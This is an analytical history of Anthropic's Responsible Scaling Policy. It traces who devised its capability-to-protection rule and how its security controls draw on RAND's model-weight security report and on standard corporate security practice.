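ARC Evals allowed an exception for a developer that believes other companies' continued scaling poses unacceptable risks and has exhausted every other way of preventing them. In some scenarios, that developer may keep scaling too, but it must tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe. Anthropic's RSP also has an exception, but it is for a more extreme emergency and doesn't require this kind of disclosure.

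### Who gets the credit

ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" of what it thought of as RSPs. It thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language, and said it was indebted to many people who had worked on similar ideas.

At the time, ARC Evals was the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano also worked. The team, now called METR, dates its separation from ARC to 4 December 2023. So when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credited ARC in a speech that November, he was referring to the same group.

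Other sources from that autumn agree about Christiano's role. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that he had recently been refining the idea and advocating for it. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* introduced him as leading the push to get AI companies to develop such policies. These sources aren't independent of him, and "refining" leaves open how much of the idea was originally his. Amodei's speech is better evidence, because Amodei had his own claim to credit for the idea.

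The evidence from 2023 suggests that Karnofsky did more to spread the design than to create it. According to a podcast transcript on Podchaser, he went on leave from Open Philanthropy in March 2023 to explore working directly on AI safety. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that he had spent much of the previous few months helping with efforts to get RSPs adopted. He also disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

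### Karnofsky's later account

In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said more about how the idea arose. He recalled talking with Christiano and the people at METR in 2023, when he sensed that the companies wanted to be seen as responsible and might make voluntary commitments to show it. He and the others looked for a commitment that would do some good and that companies might adopt. The result was a map from capabilities to protections, in which a company says that if its AI can do X, it will do Y.

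In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced the policy with a very different third version, Karnofsky wrote that he had worked with METR in 2023 to "develop and pitch the basic idea" of RSPs. As he remembered it, the main purpose was to give companies a reason to develop protections quickly, because a company that had declared it unsafe to train a certain model without certain protections would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of not having them.

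Karnofsky also explained that the designers arrived at such demanding standards by asking what it would take to make the risk low, rather than what a company could manage. He assumed that the companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would object to anything that wasn't. He already doubted that anyone could protect weights against states if very powerful AI arrived soon, but he thought it was worth first agreeing that such protection was desirable. He took responsibility for having emphasized the security of model weights, which he now considers a less obvious priority than he did then.

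Karnofsky is an interested party, and he gave this account two to three years after the events. He led Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025. By 2026 he was also defending a new policy whose development he had led. That policy drops the implied promise to pause unilaterally, and his case for it is stronger if the original designers never thought of the RSP as such a promise.

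Karnofsky's account of who was involved is fairly safe, since it fits what he and ARC Evals wrote in 2023. They differ slightly on his role, because ARC Evals thanked him for framing and language, while he remembers helping to develop the idea. His account of the purpose deserves more caution. He says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, and the exception for reckless competitors supports this. But in October 2023 Christiano said that policies like Anthropic's reduce risk partly by making a pause more likely, so at least one of the designers seems to have valued a pause more than Karnofsky's account suggests.

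In the summer of 2023, Karnofsky told podcast listeners that states might steal model weights. In the same months, he promoted a design in which a company must secure its weights before it builds a dangerous model. He is the clearest personal link between the community's warnings and the rule. But he should not be credited with putting security into the design, because anyone who asks how to keep a bioweapons-capable model from terrorists will soon think of theft, even without reading an essay about it.

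### Biosafety levels

Anthropic loosely modeled its policy on biosafety levels, which already contain most of the rule. A laboratory working with more dangerous germs needs stronger containment, which must be in place before the germs arrive. Anthropic could in principle have copied both the graded protections and the requirement to have them ready in advance without speaking to ARC Evals.

The biosafety analogy fails when it comes to knowing which level is needed. In The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a transcript of a later event, Amodei describes the biosafety system as a ranking of pathogens by how dangerous they are. Microbiologists usually know which pathogen they are about to handle, but AI developers know only roughly how much better their next model will be, not which particular skills it will have. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s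 prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously acquire a rocket boost.

For this reason a scaling policy needs repeated tests during training and a plan for what to do if one goes badly. Biosafety levels offer little help with either, and ARC Evals was working on both. Biosafety rules are also mainly meant to prevent accidents, such as a laboratory worker becoming infected, while the security rules in the RSP are mainly meant to prevent theft. Anthropic also pointed out in its announcement that the biosafety system is relatively stable, while the AI levels would almost certainly need rapid revision.

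ARC Evals' post contains no numbered levels and doesn't mention biosafety. Amodei told the summit that he had personally devised and proposed the ASL system, and the other accounts don't contradict him. So the numbered levels and the biosafety analogy look like Anthropic's contribution. They made the rule easier to explain and broke it into steps, but a company could adopt the rule without them.

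### Earlier proposals to test models before scaling them

By May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* had already proposed that tests for dangerous capabilities should inform a company's decisions about training, deployment and security. The paper had 21 authors, including Christiano, Jack Clark of Anthropic, two people from OpenAI and many from Google DeepMind.

Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to study weaker models before a large training run and to test the new model at regular intervals during it. If the results were worrying enough, the developer should delay or pause the run, and could then investigate the cause, change the training method, or train a smaller model. A footnote suggests having other work ready for the idle computers and not promising customers a release date. Anthropic later made a similar commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

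"Model evaluation for extreme risks" said that models at risk of having dangerous capabilities would need "strong and novel security controls" against insiders, outsiders (including states) and the model itself. This is very close to the rule in the RSP, but the paper did not make security a condition for continuing to train. It proposed that a developer pause when a model is too dangerous, and make the model safer or smaller before going on. Under the RSP, a developer may continue training and build the dangerous model once it can keep that model secure. In its announcement, Anthropic presented this as an advantage, because it rewards the company for solving safety problems "as a way to unlock further scaling".

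*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) followed in July with a similar proposal for safety standards, under which developers would assess which dangerous capabilities a model has or could have, and how controllable it is. The hope was that the results might help developers predict dangerous capabilities before training, so here too the remedy was to avoid building the dangerous model. The paper probably came out too late to have given Anthropic the basic idea.

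| Part of the rule | Biosafety levels | Anthropic, March 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | ARC Evals, September 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More danger calls for more protection | Yes | Yes, past one threshold | Yes | Yes |
| The protection includes security against theft | Not the main concern | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of the model show when it applies | No | Outside evaluation promised | Yes | Yes |
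| Building must wait for the protection | Yes | Yes | Not for security | Yes |
| Numbered levels | Yes | No | No | No |

The two documents also overlap slightly in wording. Shevlane and colleagues defined an extreme risk as one on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe includes thousands of deaths and the same hundreds of billions of dollars. Clark co-wrote the paper and works at Anthropic, so this overlap is what one would expect from people who talk to each other regularly, and it doesn't show who had the idea first.

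### What Anthropic had before ARC Evals advised it

The best evidence that Anthropic had the idea independently is a plan it announced six months before the RSP. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, said the company planned to soon make public commitments to "only develop models beyond a certain capability threshold if safety standards can be ..." and to let an independent organization evaluate its models' capabilities and safety.

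That is a capability threshold with a condition for passing it, which is the core of the rule. Anthropic didn't mention security among the standards, though elsewhere it listed security as one of the areas that its worries about dangerous technology affected. It also set only one threshold, while the RSP has several levels. But half a year before the RSP, Anthropic had already decided to make developing stronger models conditional on safety.

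It is much less clear that Anthropic had decided this alone. Painter dates the first formulation of these commitments to early 2023, which could be shortly before or shortly after 8 March. ARC Evals tested Claude around the same time, and the promise to admit an outside evaluator describes the sort of work it was doing. The dates would fit ARC Evals suggesting the whole plan to Anthropic, ARC Evals developing a rough version that Anthropic already had, or the two working it out in conversation. No public source shows when ARC Evals began advising Anthropic or what the company had drafted by then.

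Most of the drafting seems to have come later. Amodei said he spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months and wrote several drafts from scratch, while another co-founder spent half their time on it for three months. If those months ran up to publication, the work began around June. By then ARC had been developing its standard for some time. Schuett and colleagues already knew about ARC's work when they opened their survey in April.

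Amodei's speech is the strongest evidence. He said that ARC had "initially suggested" responsible scaling policies, and in the same speech he took credit for the ASL system himself. As a chief executive taking credit for one part of the policy, he had little reason to credit someone else with another part unless they had devised it. He may have been being polite to a collaborator, but he would hardly have needed the word "initially" for that. He later said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic was the first to have a responsible scaling policy, which is consistent with ARC having thought of the idea.

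People used "RSP" both for ARC Evals' general design and for Anthropic's actual policy. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a complaint that the two "are getting conflated a bunch", with ARC Evals' staff describing an ideal while only one real example existed. The complaint was about whether the real policy deserved the praise due to the ideal one, but the same confusion can affect accounts of who devised the security rule. Amodei credited ARC with the general idea, which doesn't show that ARC wrote Anthropic's security requirements or decided at which level each one should take effect.

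Most likely, Christiano and his colleagues at ARC proposed the general rule in early 2023, Karnofsky helped present and promote it, and Anthropic turned it into numbered levels modeled on biosafety levels. The March promise leaves a real chance that Anthropic had part of the rule first. Either way, the rule came from people in or close to the AI safety community. Most of them were working on how to test models and when to stop training them, and the rule can be explained without the essays on security.

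## What did RAND's report on model weights contribute?

A company that accepts the rule still has to decide what stronger security consists of. ARC Evals left the details to the developer, and Ladish and Heim had also said little about them. Anthropic drew on RAND's then-unfinished report on model weights for these details.

RAND released an interim version that autumn, soon after the RSP took effect, and announced the final version, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in its newsletter of 30 May 2024. The text changed between the two versions. The interim report listed about 40 ways of stealing weights, according to VentureBeat's December 2023 article *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, and the final report lists 38. Comparing the RSP with the final report therefore means comparing it with a later version of the draft that Anthropic used.

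### Thirty-two interviews and 38 ways to steal a model

In its final report, RAND (2024) considered only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, partly because weights are extremely valuable to a thief and partly because they are easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A leading model's weights fill terabytes and few people need to copy them, whereas an engineer can memorize its architecture.

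The main evidence was interviews with 32 people (31, according to the report's conclusion). Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six were other senior staff there, and four were independent experts who used to work at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats. So 18 of the 32 worked or had worked at the kind of company whose security was in question.

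The researchers first sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. They then listed 38 ways of getting at the weights, which they called attack vectors. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that it had happened in secret. The vectors range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the report's lead author, described phone malware that listens to someone typing at a nearby computer and works out the password from the sound of the keys.

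Next, experts scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic security. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The researchers roughly averaged the experts' opinions and discarded any that a documented attack contradicted.

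Finally, the researchers assigned defences to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the matching class of attacker. A defence against a vector belongs at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that vector. For example, using invented numbers, if eavesdropping on a computer's electrical emissions scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, protection against it would first appear at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors follow this pattern and are likely to be feasible only for the top two classes. The researchers then revised the levels in further rounds with the experts, so the scores alone don't determine them.

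| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures | Nearest Anthropic level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, off-the-shelf security products | None |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside reviews | ASL-2 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, two independent layers of security | ASL-3 |
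| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on output built into the hardware, four independent layers | ASL-4 sketch, in part |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority (OC5) | A completely isolated network, protection fit for top-secret material, eight independent layers | ASL-4 sketch, in part |

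The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

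Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, and others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation in favour of cutting. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full access and is 98% sure that each one won't leak the weights. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. This treats the employees as independent and takes the 98% as given, but it explains why RAND put so much emphasis on software that lets people use a model without being able to copy it.

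### How closely Anthropic's levels match RAND's

Anthropic said it worked from an early version of RAND's lists, and the wording alone would be strong evidence of this. One of its ASL-2 requirements is that "continuous vulnerability management must ensure adaptations match infosec developments". That sentence is hard to follow without the SL2 entry in RAND's final report, "Continuous vulnerability management and adaptation to information security developments". Anthropic seems to have turned a list of labels into sentences. At ASL-3 it wanted to enforce security "through code, limiting reliance on manual compliance", and RAND's SL3 includes "Enforcement of security policies through code rather than manual compliance". Many companies do these things, but two drafters working separately would be unlikely to describe so many of them in the same words.

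Anthropic and RAND also sort the measures into similar levels. Nearly everything in Anthropic's ASL-2 list appears at SL2 in RAND's final report, and most of the ASL-3 list appears at SL3. Roughly the same division therefore existed by September 2023. RAND probably made it, since Anthropic describes its appendix as a summary of RAND's work, though Anthropic could have made the division and RAND could have kept it.

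An ASL, however, depends on how dangerous a model is, whereas an SL describes the security needed to stop a given kind of attacker. RAND said explicitly that its levels do not imply what security outcomes a developer should aim for. Anthropic itself decided that a model able to help with bioweapons needs protection against terrorists but not yet full protection against states, and it could not have derived that decision from RAND's scale.

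The levels also differ on insider threats. Anthropic promised an insider threat program at ASL-2, while RAND placed one at SL3. RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and RAND warned that they are one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Anthropic's stricter promise is consistent with its statement that it was keeping commitments it made earlier that year, which it says covered insider threats.

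Anthropic's ASL-3 list included some measures that RAND later placed at levels other than SL3. Of the two software standards that Anthropic named, RAND's final report puts SSDF at SL2 and SLSA at SL4. A rule that devices may run only approved software is also at SL4. Anthropic's summary omits some of RAND's SL3 requirements, including two independent layers of security and compliance with the US government standard NIST SP 800-171. These differences prove little, because Anthropic said that its summary was incomplete, and RAND may have moved measures between levels after September.

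Anthropic's ASL-3 covers nearly the same attackers as RAND's OC3. Both lists include hacker groups, terrorists and industrial spies, and the ten or so state-backed groups that Anthropic excluded would mostly fall into OC4. But RAND also included disgruntled employees in OC3. Anthropic's definition of non-state attackers doesn't mention employees, although its appendix has several measures against them.

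Anthropic also promised that states could not steal an ASL-3 model without "significant expense", and SL3 contains no such promise. RAND gives a reason to distrust this way of measuring security. A state that already owns the tools for an attack can reuse them, so another theft may cost it far less than an outsider would estimate from the price of building those tools. A company could honestly believe it had made theft expensive when the states it had in mind had already paid most of the cost.

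The ASL-4 sketch combines elements of RAND's top two levels, SL4 and SL5. It mentions confidential computing, in which hardware protects data even while it is being processed, and RAND places this at SL4. It also mentions protection fit for top-secret material, which RAND places at SL5. The goal of making theft prohibitively costly for states, even when many employees help them, is closer to SL5. If the sketch does amount to SL5, Anthropic had described a standard that RAND, eight months later, would judge impossible to meet. That judgment is consistent with Anthropic's own expectation that it would need new research.

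The RSP covers two risks that RAND's report doesn't. Its ASL-4 sketch raises the possibility that the model itself might help thieves. None of RAND's 38 attack vectors involves this, so the concern probably came from ARC Evals' work on autonomous AI. Anthropic also promised to restrict knowledge of its training techniques, which RAND left out of its study. RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applied the same method to techniques and know-how and found 44 ways to obtain them. It concluded that such knowledge is much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories.

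### Who started the study and who paid for it

RAND carried out the study at its Meselson Center, which Nevo directed. The center works on biological threats and emerging technologies. RAND named no client in the report and said only that "gifts from RAND supporters" paid for the work, so it most likely started the study itself, without a commission from a government or an AI company.

Open Philanthropy was one of the supporters. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, published in December 2023, reported that gifts including Open Philanthropy's had funded both the Meselson Center and the report on weights. Open Philanthropy's own descriptions of its gifts are less specific. In April 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who put it towards a training program in technology policy and a research fund on emerging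 technology and security. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records that it gave another $10.5 million in October on similar terms, which went to the same program and fund, RAND's graduate school and a new center for research on China.

Neither description mentions model weights. The October gift also came too late to have paid for the draft that Anthropic used in September, though it could have supported the final report. The research fund set up in April is the most likely source of money for the early work. Another possible source is a separate $14 million gift for biosecurity, the Meselson Center's other field. Open Philanthropy left that gift to Matheny's discretion too. Open Philanthropy's money very likely helped pay for the report, but nobody has published how much it contributed.

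Luke Muehlhauser, who co-wrote the 2019 essay on security careers, recommended both of the 2023 gifts to RAND for emerging technology. RAND then worked out how to protect AI models from theft. His role connects a community warning to the RSP's security controls in a few steps, but the connection is incomplete. Matheny decided how to spend the gifts, and there is no public evidence that Muehlhauser asked for a study of weights or knew that one was coming.

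### The authors

The interim report had five authors: Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Matheny. The final version omits Matheny and adds Yogev Bar-On and Henry Bradley. All of them worked at RAND except Lahav, who ran the security firm Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular.

VentureBeat described all five of the interim report's authors as strongly connected to effective altruism, but its evidence was uneven. Nevo had written on an effective altruism site that he was excited about almost anything related to the movement. VentureBeat relied on a Politico article that called Matheny and Alstott well-known effective altruists, and it offered nothing specific about Karpur or Lahav.

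The authors' careers would also have qualified them to write the report without any such link. Matheny and Alstott had worked together at the White House on technology and national security, and Matheny had earlier been at IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies. Nevo had built machine-learning systems that forecast floods.

When VentureBeat asked Nevo about the connections, he said they shouldn't surprise anyone, because effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, and anyone who had been in the field for long had probably met them. He was responding partly to what he saw as a conspiratorial tone in the Politico article, and his answer is a reasonable reply to a charge of conspiracy. But it also comes close to admitting that the community influenced the report. If the people who worried about the theft of AI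 models in 2023 mostly knew each other through this community, a report on the subject would naturally carry the community's concerns.

Ladish saw RAND's work as the next step. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (February 2024), he said RAND was trying to map out what was really required.

### A worked example: the acknowledgments

RAND added a list of acknowledgments when it revised the final report in June 2024. Counting everyone on the list gives a better picture of whether the report was a product of the AI safety community than picking out only the familiar names or only the government officials.

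RAND thanks 18 experts by name for their insights and contributions to the ideas, 11 people for editing, reviewing and strategic thinking, and two peer reviewers. It gives affiliations only for the peer reviewers, so the groups below are based on the jobs the others were publicly known for at the time.

| Group | People | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety community | Paul Christiano, Lennart Heim, Holden Karnofsky | 3 |
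| Company security chiefs | Vijay Bolina (Google DeepMind), Jason Clinton (Anthropic), Phil Venables (Google Cloud) | 3 |
| White House cybersecurity officials, serving or former | Chris Inglis, Anne Neuberger | 2 |
| Other experts thanked for ideas | Lisa Einstein, Mark Greaves, Geoffrey Irving, Eric Lang, Jade Leung, Tara Michels-Clark, Nikhil Mulani, Ned Nguyen, Nicole Nichols, Chris Rohlf, Wim van der Schoot, Heather Williams | 12 |
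| Others thanked for editing, reviewing or strategy | Arwen Bicknell, Chad Heitzenrater, Gabriel Kulp, Jason Matheny, James Torr, Mary Vaiana, N. Peter Whitehead, Henry Willis, Li Ang Zhang | 9 |
| Peer reviewers | Michael Vermeer (RAND), Josh Wallin (Center for a New American Security) | 2 |

By this count, three of the 31 people come from the safety community. Of the three, only Christiano is among the experts RAND thanks for ideas. Karnofsky and Heim are in the other list, thanked for strategic thinking, which could mean anything from suggesting the whole approach to commenting on a draft.

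The count depends on how people are classified. Irving and Leung had worked on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Clinton and van der Schoot, who both worked on security at Anthropic, ran an information security book club for people who considered themselves aligned with effective altruism, according to VentureBeat. Adding these four brings the community's total to seven. Sorting strictly by employer, however, would make Christiano an official, because he had joined the US government's AI Safety Institute shortly before the report came out.

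The list also omits at least 14 of the 32 people RAND interviewed, since it names only 18 experts. Government specialists have reason to stay anonymous, so the list may make the role of companies and the safety community in the report look larger than it was.

Most importantly for the RSP, the acknowledgments come from the 2024 text, and RAND doesn't say when each person helped. Neuberger might have advised RAND in the summer of 2023, or she might have commented on a chapter the following spring, in which case she had no effect on anything Anthropic read before September 2023. The same is true of Karnofsky and Heim. The acknowledgments show what sort of people RAND consulted over the whole project, but not who shaped the draft.

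The people involved in the report have stayed in touch. Nevo, Lahav, Clinton, van der Schoot, Bolina and Nichols all appear on a later list of people at the AI Security Forum, which brings together specialists in AI, security and policy. The report may have first brought some of them together, so their later contact is weak evidence about their ties in 2023.

### Advice in both directions

Some of what Anthropic took from RAND's draft may have originated at Anthropic. Anthropic credits RAND's authors, and RAND thanks Clinton, Anthropic's head of security, who had joined in about March 2023, before the company consulted the authors about its ASL-3 measures. RAND also interviewed eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies and describes the interviews as a primary source for its recommendations.

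Matheny connected RAND and Anthropic at a higher level. In 2023 he co-wrote the interim report and sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's board consults on changes to the RSP. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and his term ended that December. He was hardly an outsider to the policy that relied on RAND's recommendations, but no public evidence suggests that he used his position to promote them.

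The policies also influenced the report. In the final version, RAND cites both the RSP and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and gives the development of such policies as one reason for arranging its recommendations in levels, which it says "align with existing voluntary policies". RAND's draft had shaped Anthropic's list of measures, and RAND then considered Anthropic's policy, among other things, when it settled the final scale. The close match between ASL-3 and SL3 therefore does not show that RAND arrived at Anthropic's levels independently.

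However, RAND also interviewed government specialists and people from the wider security industry, and its conclusions were unflattering to AI developers. Nevo told VentureBeat in December 2023 that "we are not on track to protecting these weights sufficiently" against the attackers who would want them in a few years. By then, Anthropic had published a policy based partly on his work.

It is hard to say where some controls came from, such as the requirement that several people approve a sensitive action. Anthropic was already introducing two-party controls before it promised multi-party ones at ASL-3, and in 2024 RAND listed multiparty authorization at SL3. Anthropic may have found the measure in the draft, RAND may have learned of it from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from common industry practice. RAND says it collected its measures from government guidance, security reports and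 academic papers as well as from its experts, so most were probably in use somewhere before either organization wrote them down.

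## How much came from security staff and existing standards?

Most of Anthropic's security controls might have appeared without the AI safety community's writing on security. Model weights are expensive to produce, and companies were protecting valuable files from theft long before AI catastrophe became a common concern. Anthropic hired a security chief from Google in April 2023, and he could have chosen many of the controls from what he already knew.

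Even Ladish, who co-wrote one of the warnings, lends support to this view. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), an AXRP podcast interview, the host suggested that protecting model weights was a general problem of corporate computer security. Ladish agreed that it was "not something intrinsic about AI systems". Many other companies also have lots of engineers and servers to defend.

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish also said that the value of the weights and a general wish to avoid harm might be enough to get companies to RAND's SL3, and some of them to SL4. He thought these incentives would not be enough for SL5, which he guessed would take about a third of an AI company's budget. Anthropic's firm commitments stop at ASL-3, which is roughly SL3. So by Ladish's estimate, Anthropic promised about as much security as a company in its position might have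 wanted anyway. He was guessing about incentives in 2024, not describing how Anthropic made its decisions, but his guess makes the controls seem less in need of a special explanation.

According to VentureBeat, the weights of Meta's original LLaMA model leaked in March 2023. Any security chief at an AI company could have seen that leak as reason enough to guard their own company's weights.

### What Anthropic was already doing in July 2023

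Anthropic published *Frontier model security* on 25 July 2023, eight weeks before the RSP took effect. In it, the company recommended that all frontier developers adopt two-party control and secure software development, both of which it was already introducing.

Two-party control means nobody can reach a critical system alone. Under the design in the post, no employee has standing access to such systems. An engineer who needs to repair one must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. A spy on the staff would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. Anthropic wanted this arrangement for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model, and thought even young companies without large budgets could manage it.

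Anthropic said that major technology companies already used two-party control widely to protect against both the most advanced attackers and their own insiders. It compared the practice to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance that require several people to review a decision.

How well the pattern works depends on the second person. A familiar version is code review, in which a colleague must approve a change to a program before it takes effect. Clinton (2025), in *Securing the AI-Powered Future*, guessed that human code review is perhaps 25% effective, because reviewers who find a change too complicated will often click "approve" anyway. He noted that companies still rely on it as their main control against financial wrongdoing under Sarbanes-Oxley, a 2002 US law on company accounts.

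Anthropic recommended SSDF and SLSA for secure software development. SSDF (the Secure Software Development Framework), from the US standards agency NIST, is a set of practices for reducing flaws in software and dealing with those that remain. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how a company can show which source code a program came from and that nobody tampered with the program along the way. Anthropic argued that both apply to AI because producing and deploying a model is almost identical to building and deploying software. Together, they would let someone trace a deployed model back to the company that developed it.

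The software industry already had a reason to follow the SSDF. In 2021 Executive Order 14028 led to new federal purchasing guidelines, and according to Anthropic, software companies invested heavily to meet them and keep their government contracts. SLSA also had backing outside the safety community. Google's *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, which came out after the RSP, presents SLSA as part of Google's approach to protecting AI models from tampering.

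Anthropic wrote that future AI could upend economic and national security affairs, and that frontier models therefore needed security "far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". But it recommended measures that large technology companies were already using, so its sense of urgency and its methods may have had different sources. It also said that it would have to go beyond these recommendations as models became more capable. The RSP has the same rule but adds thresholds.

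When Anthropic put these controls at ASL-3 in the RSP, it promised work that was already in progress. *Security controls including securing model weights*, Anthropic's later statement for the UK government, still relied on the July post. It repeated the post's opening sentence and referred readers to a blog post, almost certainly the same one, for the details.

### Other borrowed practices

The ASL-2 list includes several practices that any business customer would recognize. In a SOC 2 audit, an outside accountant examines whether a company's controls are suitable and effective. Companies that sell software to other businesses often need a SOC 2 report to win contracts, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to get one.

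A zero trust network checks every request, wherever it comes from, so a thief gains little just by getting onto the office network. In Anthropic's version, staff must connect from approved devices.

An insider threat program starts from the assumption that an attacker has already compromised an employee or an employee's computer. Clinton compared a company to an onion with its most valuable possessions at the centre, and said the security team's job was to stop the attacker from moving inwards. He said security teams had generally been dealing with insider threat for the last decade, which dates the practice to about 2015, four years before the community's first essay on security.

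### The security chief from Google

Clinton joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer, according to Databricks' speaker biography, *Jason Clinton*. At Google, he had most recently led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser, working on defence against advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and patient attackers, many of them working for states. He would have known that states steal from technology companies without reading it in an essay. The Stack reported that Anthropic hired its next security chief from another technology company, choosing Vitaly Gudanets, who had run cybersecurity at Netflix, and kept Clinton as his deputy.

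His stated reason for guarding the weights is less typical of an ordinary corporate security team. In December 2023 he told VentureBeat that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting the file that contains them. He knew that some people attributed this to the weights' value as intellectual property, but he said Anthropic was much more concerned about non-proliferation, meaning keeping powerful technology away from malicious or irresponsible actors. The same worry about careless thieves appears in the RSP and the essays of 2019 and 2022.

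Clinton could have picked up this way of thinking from the community, from his new colleagues, or from the RSP itself, which was three months old by then. He had some contact with the community, and Ladish, in his 2024 talk, praised a reading group that Clinton had run to train security engineers. But a December interview can't show what Clinton believed when he arrived in April, or whether he had non-proliferation in mind when he chose particular controls.

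The people Clinton hired probably pushed the controls towards general security practice. He told VentureBeat that AI security experts didn't exist, so he looked for the best security engineers who were willing to learn quickly. Engineers like that already know how to segment a network or run a bug bounty, and they learn about model weights on the job.

Security teams also have a reason to rely on standards because their results are hard to measure, a problem discussed on AXRP. An engineer who keeps a service running can measure how often it goes down, but a security engineer who sees no break-in may have stopped the spies, failed to notice them, or never had any. Ladish recalled putting controls in place at Anthropic and wondering how anybody would know whether they were working. Without a way to measure results, a team would struggle to show that a more original approach was better than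 copying what respected companies do.

### Thirty-one measures and their precedents

The security appendix to Anthropic's RSP contains about 31 separate measures. The table gives the earliest public precedent found for each. Where it gives a date, the practice existed or was under discussion by then, and many of the general practices are surely much older.

Several entries come from a March 2022 80,000 Hours interview with Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect. The entries for two large technology companies come from the reader of Ladish and Heim's essay who had worked at both. Measures marked "general" are ones a bank might equally adopt, those marked "weights" cover the handling of the weights themselves, and those marked "queries" govern what people ask a running model.

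| Level | Measure | Earliest public precedent found | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-2 | Regular reviews of suppliers | Two large technology companies | General |
| ASL-2 | Frequent updates and vulnerability management | Corporate networks, before 2022 | General |
| ASL-2 | Visitor logs and office access controls | US military sites, by 2022 | General |
| ASL-2 | Security keys for sensitive actions | Ladish and Heim, 2022 | General |
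| ASL-2 | Regular staff training | Ladish and Heim, 2022 | General |
| ASL-2 | Systems secure by design and by default | Ladish and Heim, 2022 | General |
| ASL-2 | Insider threat program, with access tied to jobs | Corporate security teams, about 2015 | General |
| ASL-2 | Rapid incident response | 80,000 Hours, 2022 | General |
| ASL-2 | Divided networks and zero trust | 80,000 Hours, 2022 (divided networks only) | General |
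| ASL-2 | Limits on copying and storing weights | 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Weights |
| ASL-2 | Monitoring software, access management, disk encryption | Common practice, undated | General |
| ASL-2 | Watching for customers who imitate the model | None found | Queries |
| ASL-2 | Outside validation such as SOC 2 | SOC 2 itself, undated | General |
| ASL-2 | Rewards for reporting flaws | Common practice, undated | General |
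| ASL-2 | Configuration management, drills, outside reviews | Common practice, undated | General |
| ASL-3 | Software inventory, SSDF and SLSA | SSDF in federal purchasing, from 2021 | General |
| ASL-3 | Security-minded hardware makers, hardened hardware | Two large technology companies | General |
| ASL-3 | Searches of the premises for intrusions | Common practice, undated | General |
| ASL-3 | Central, restricted storage for weights | 80,000 Hours, 2022 | Weights |
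| ASL-3 | Stronger network divisions, secure cloud design | 80,000 Hours, 2022 | General |
| ASL-3 | Access to weights only through managed interfaces | OpenAI's release of GPT-3, 2020 (outside users only) | Weights |
| ASL-3 | Monitoring of staff access to weights, with notice | 80,000 Hours, 2022 (monitoring only) | Weights |
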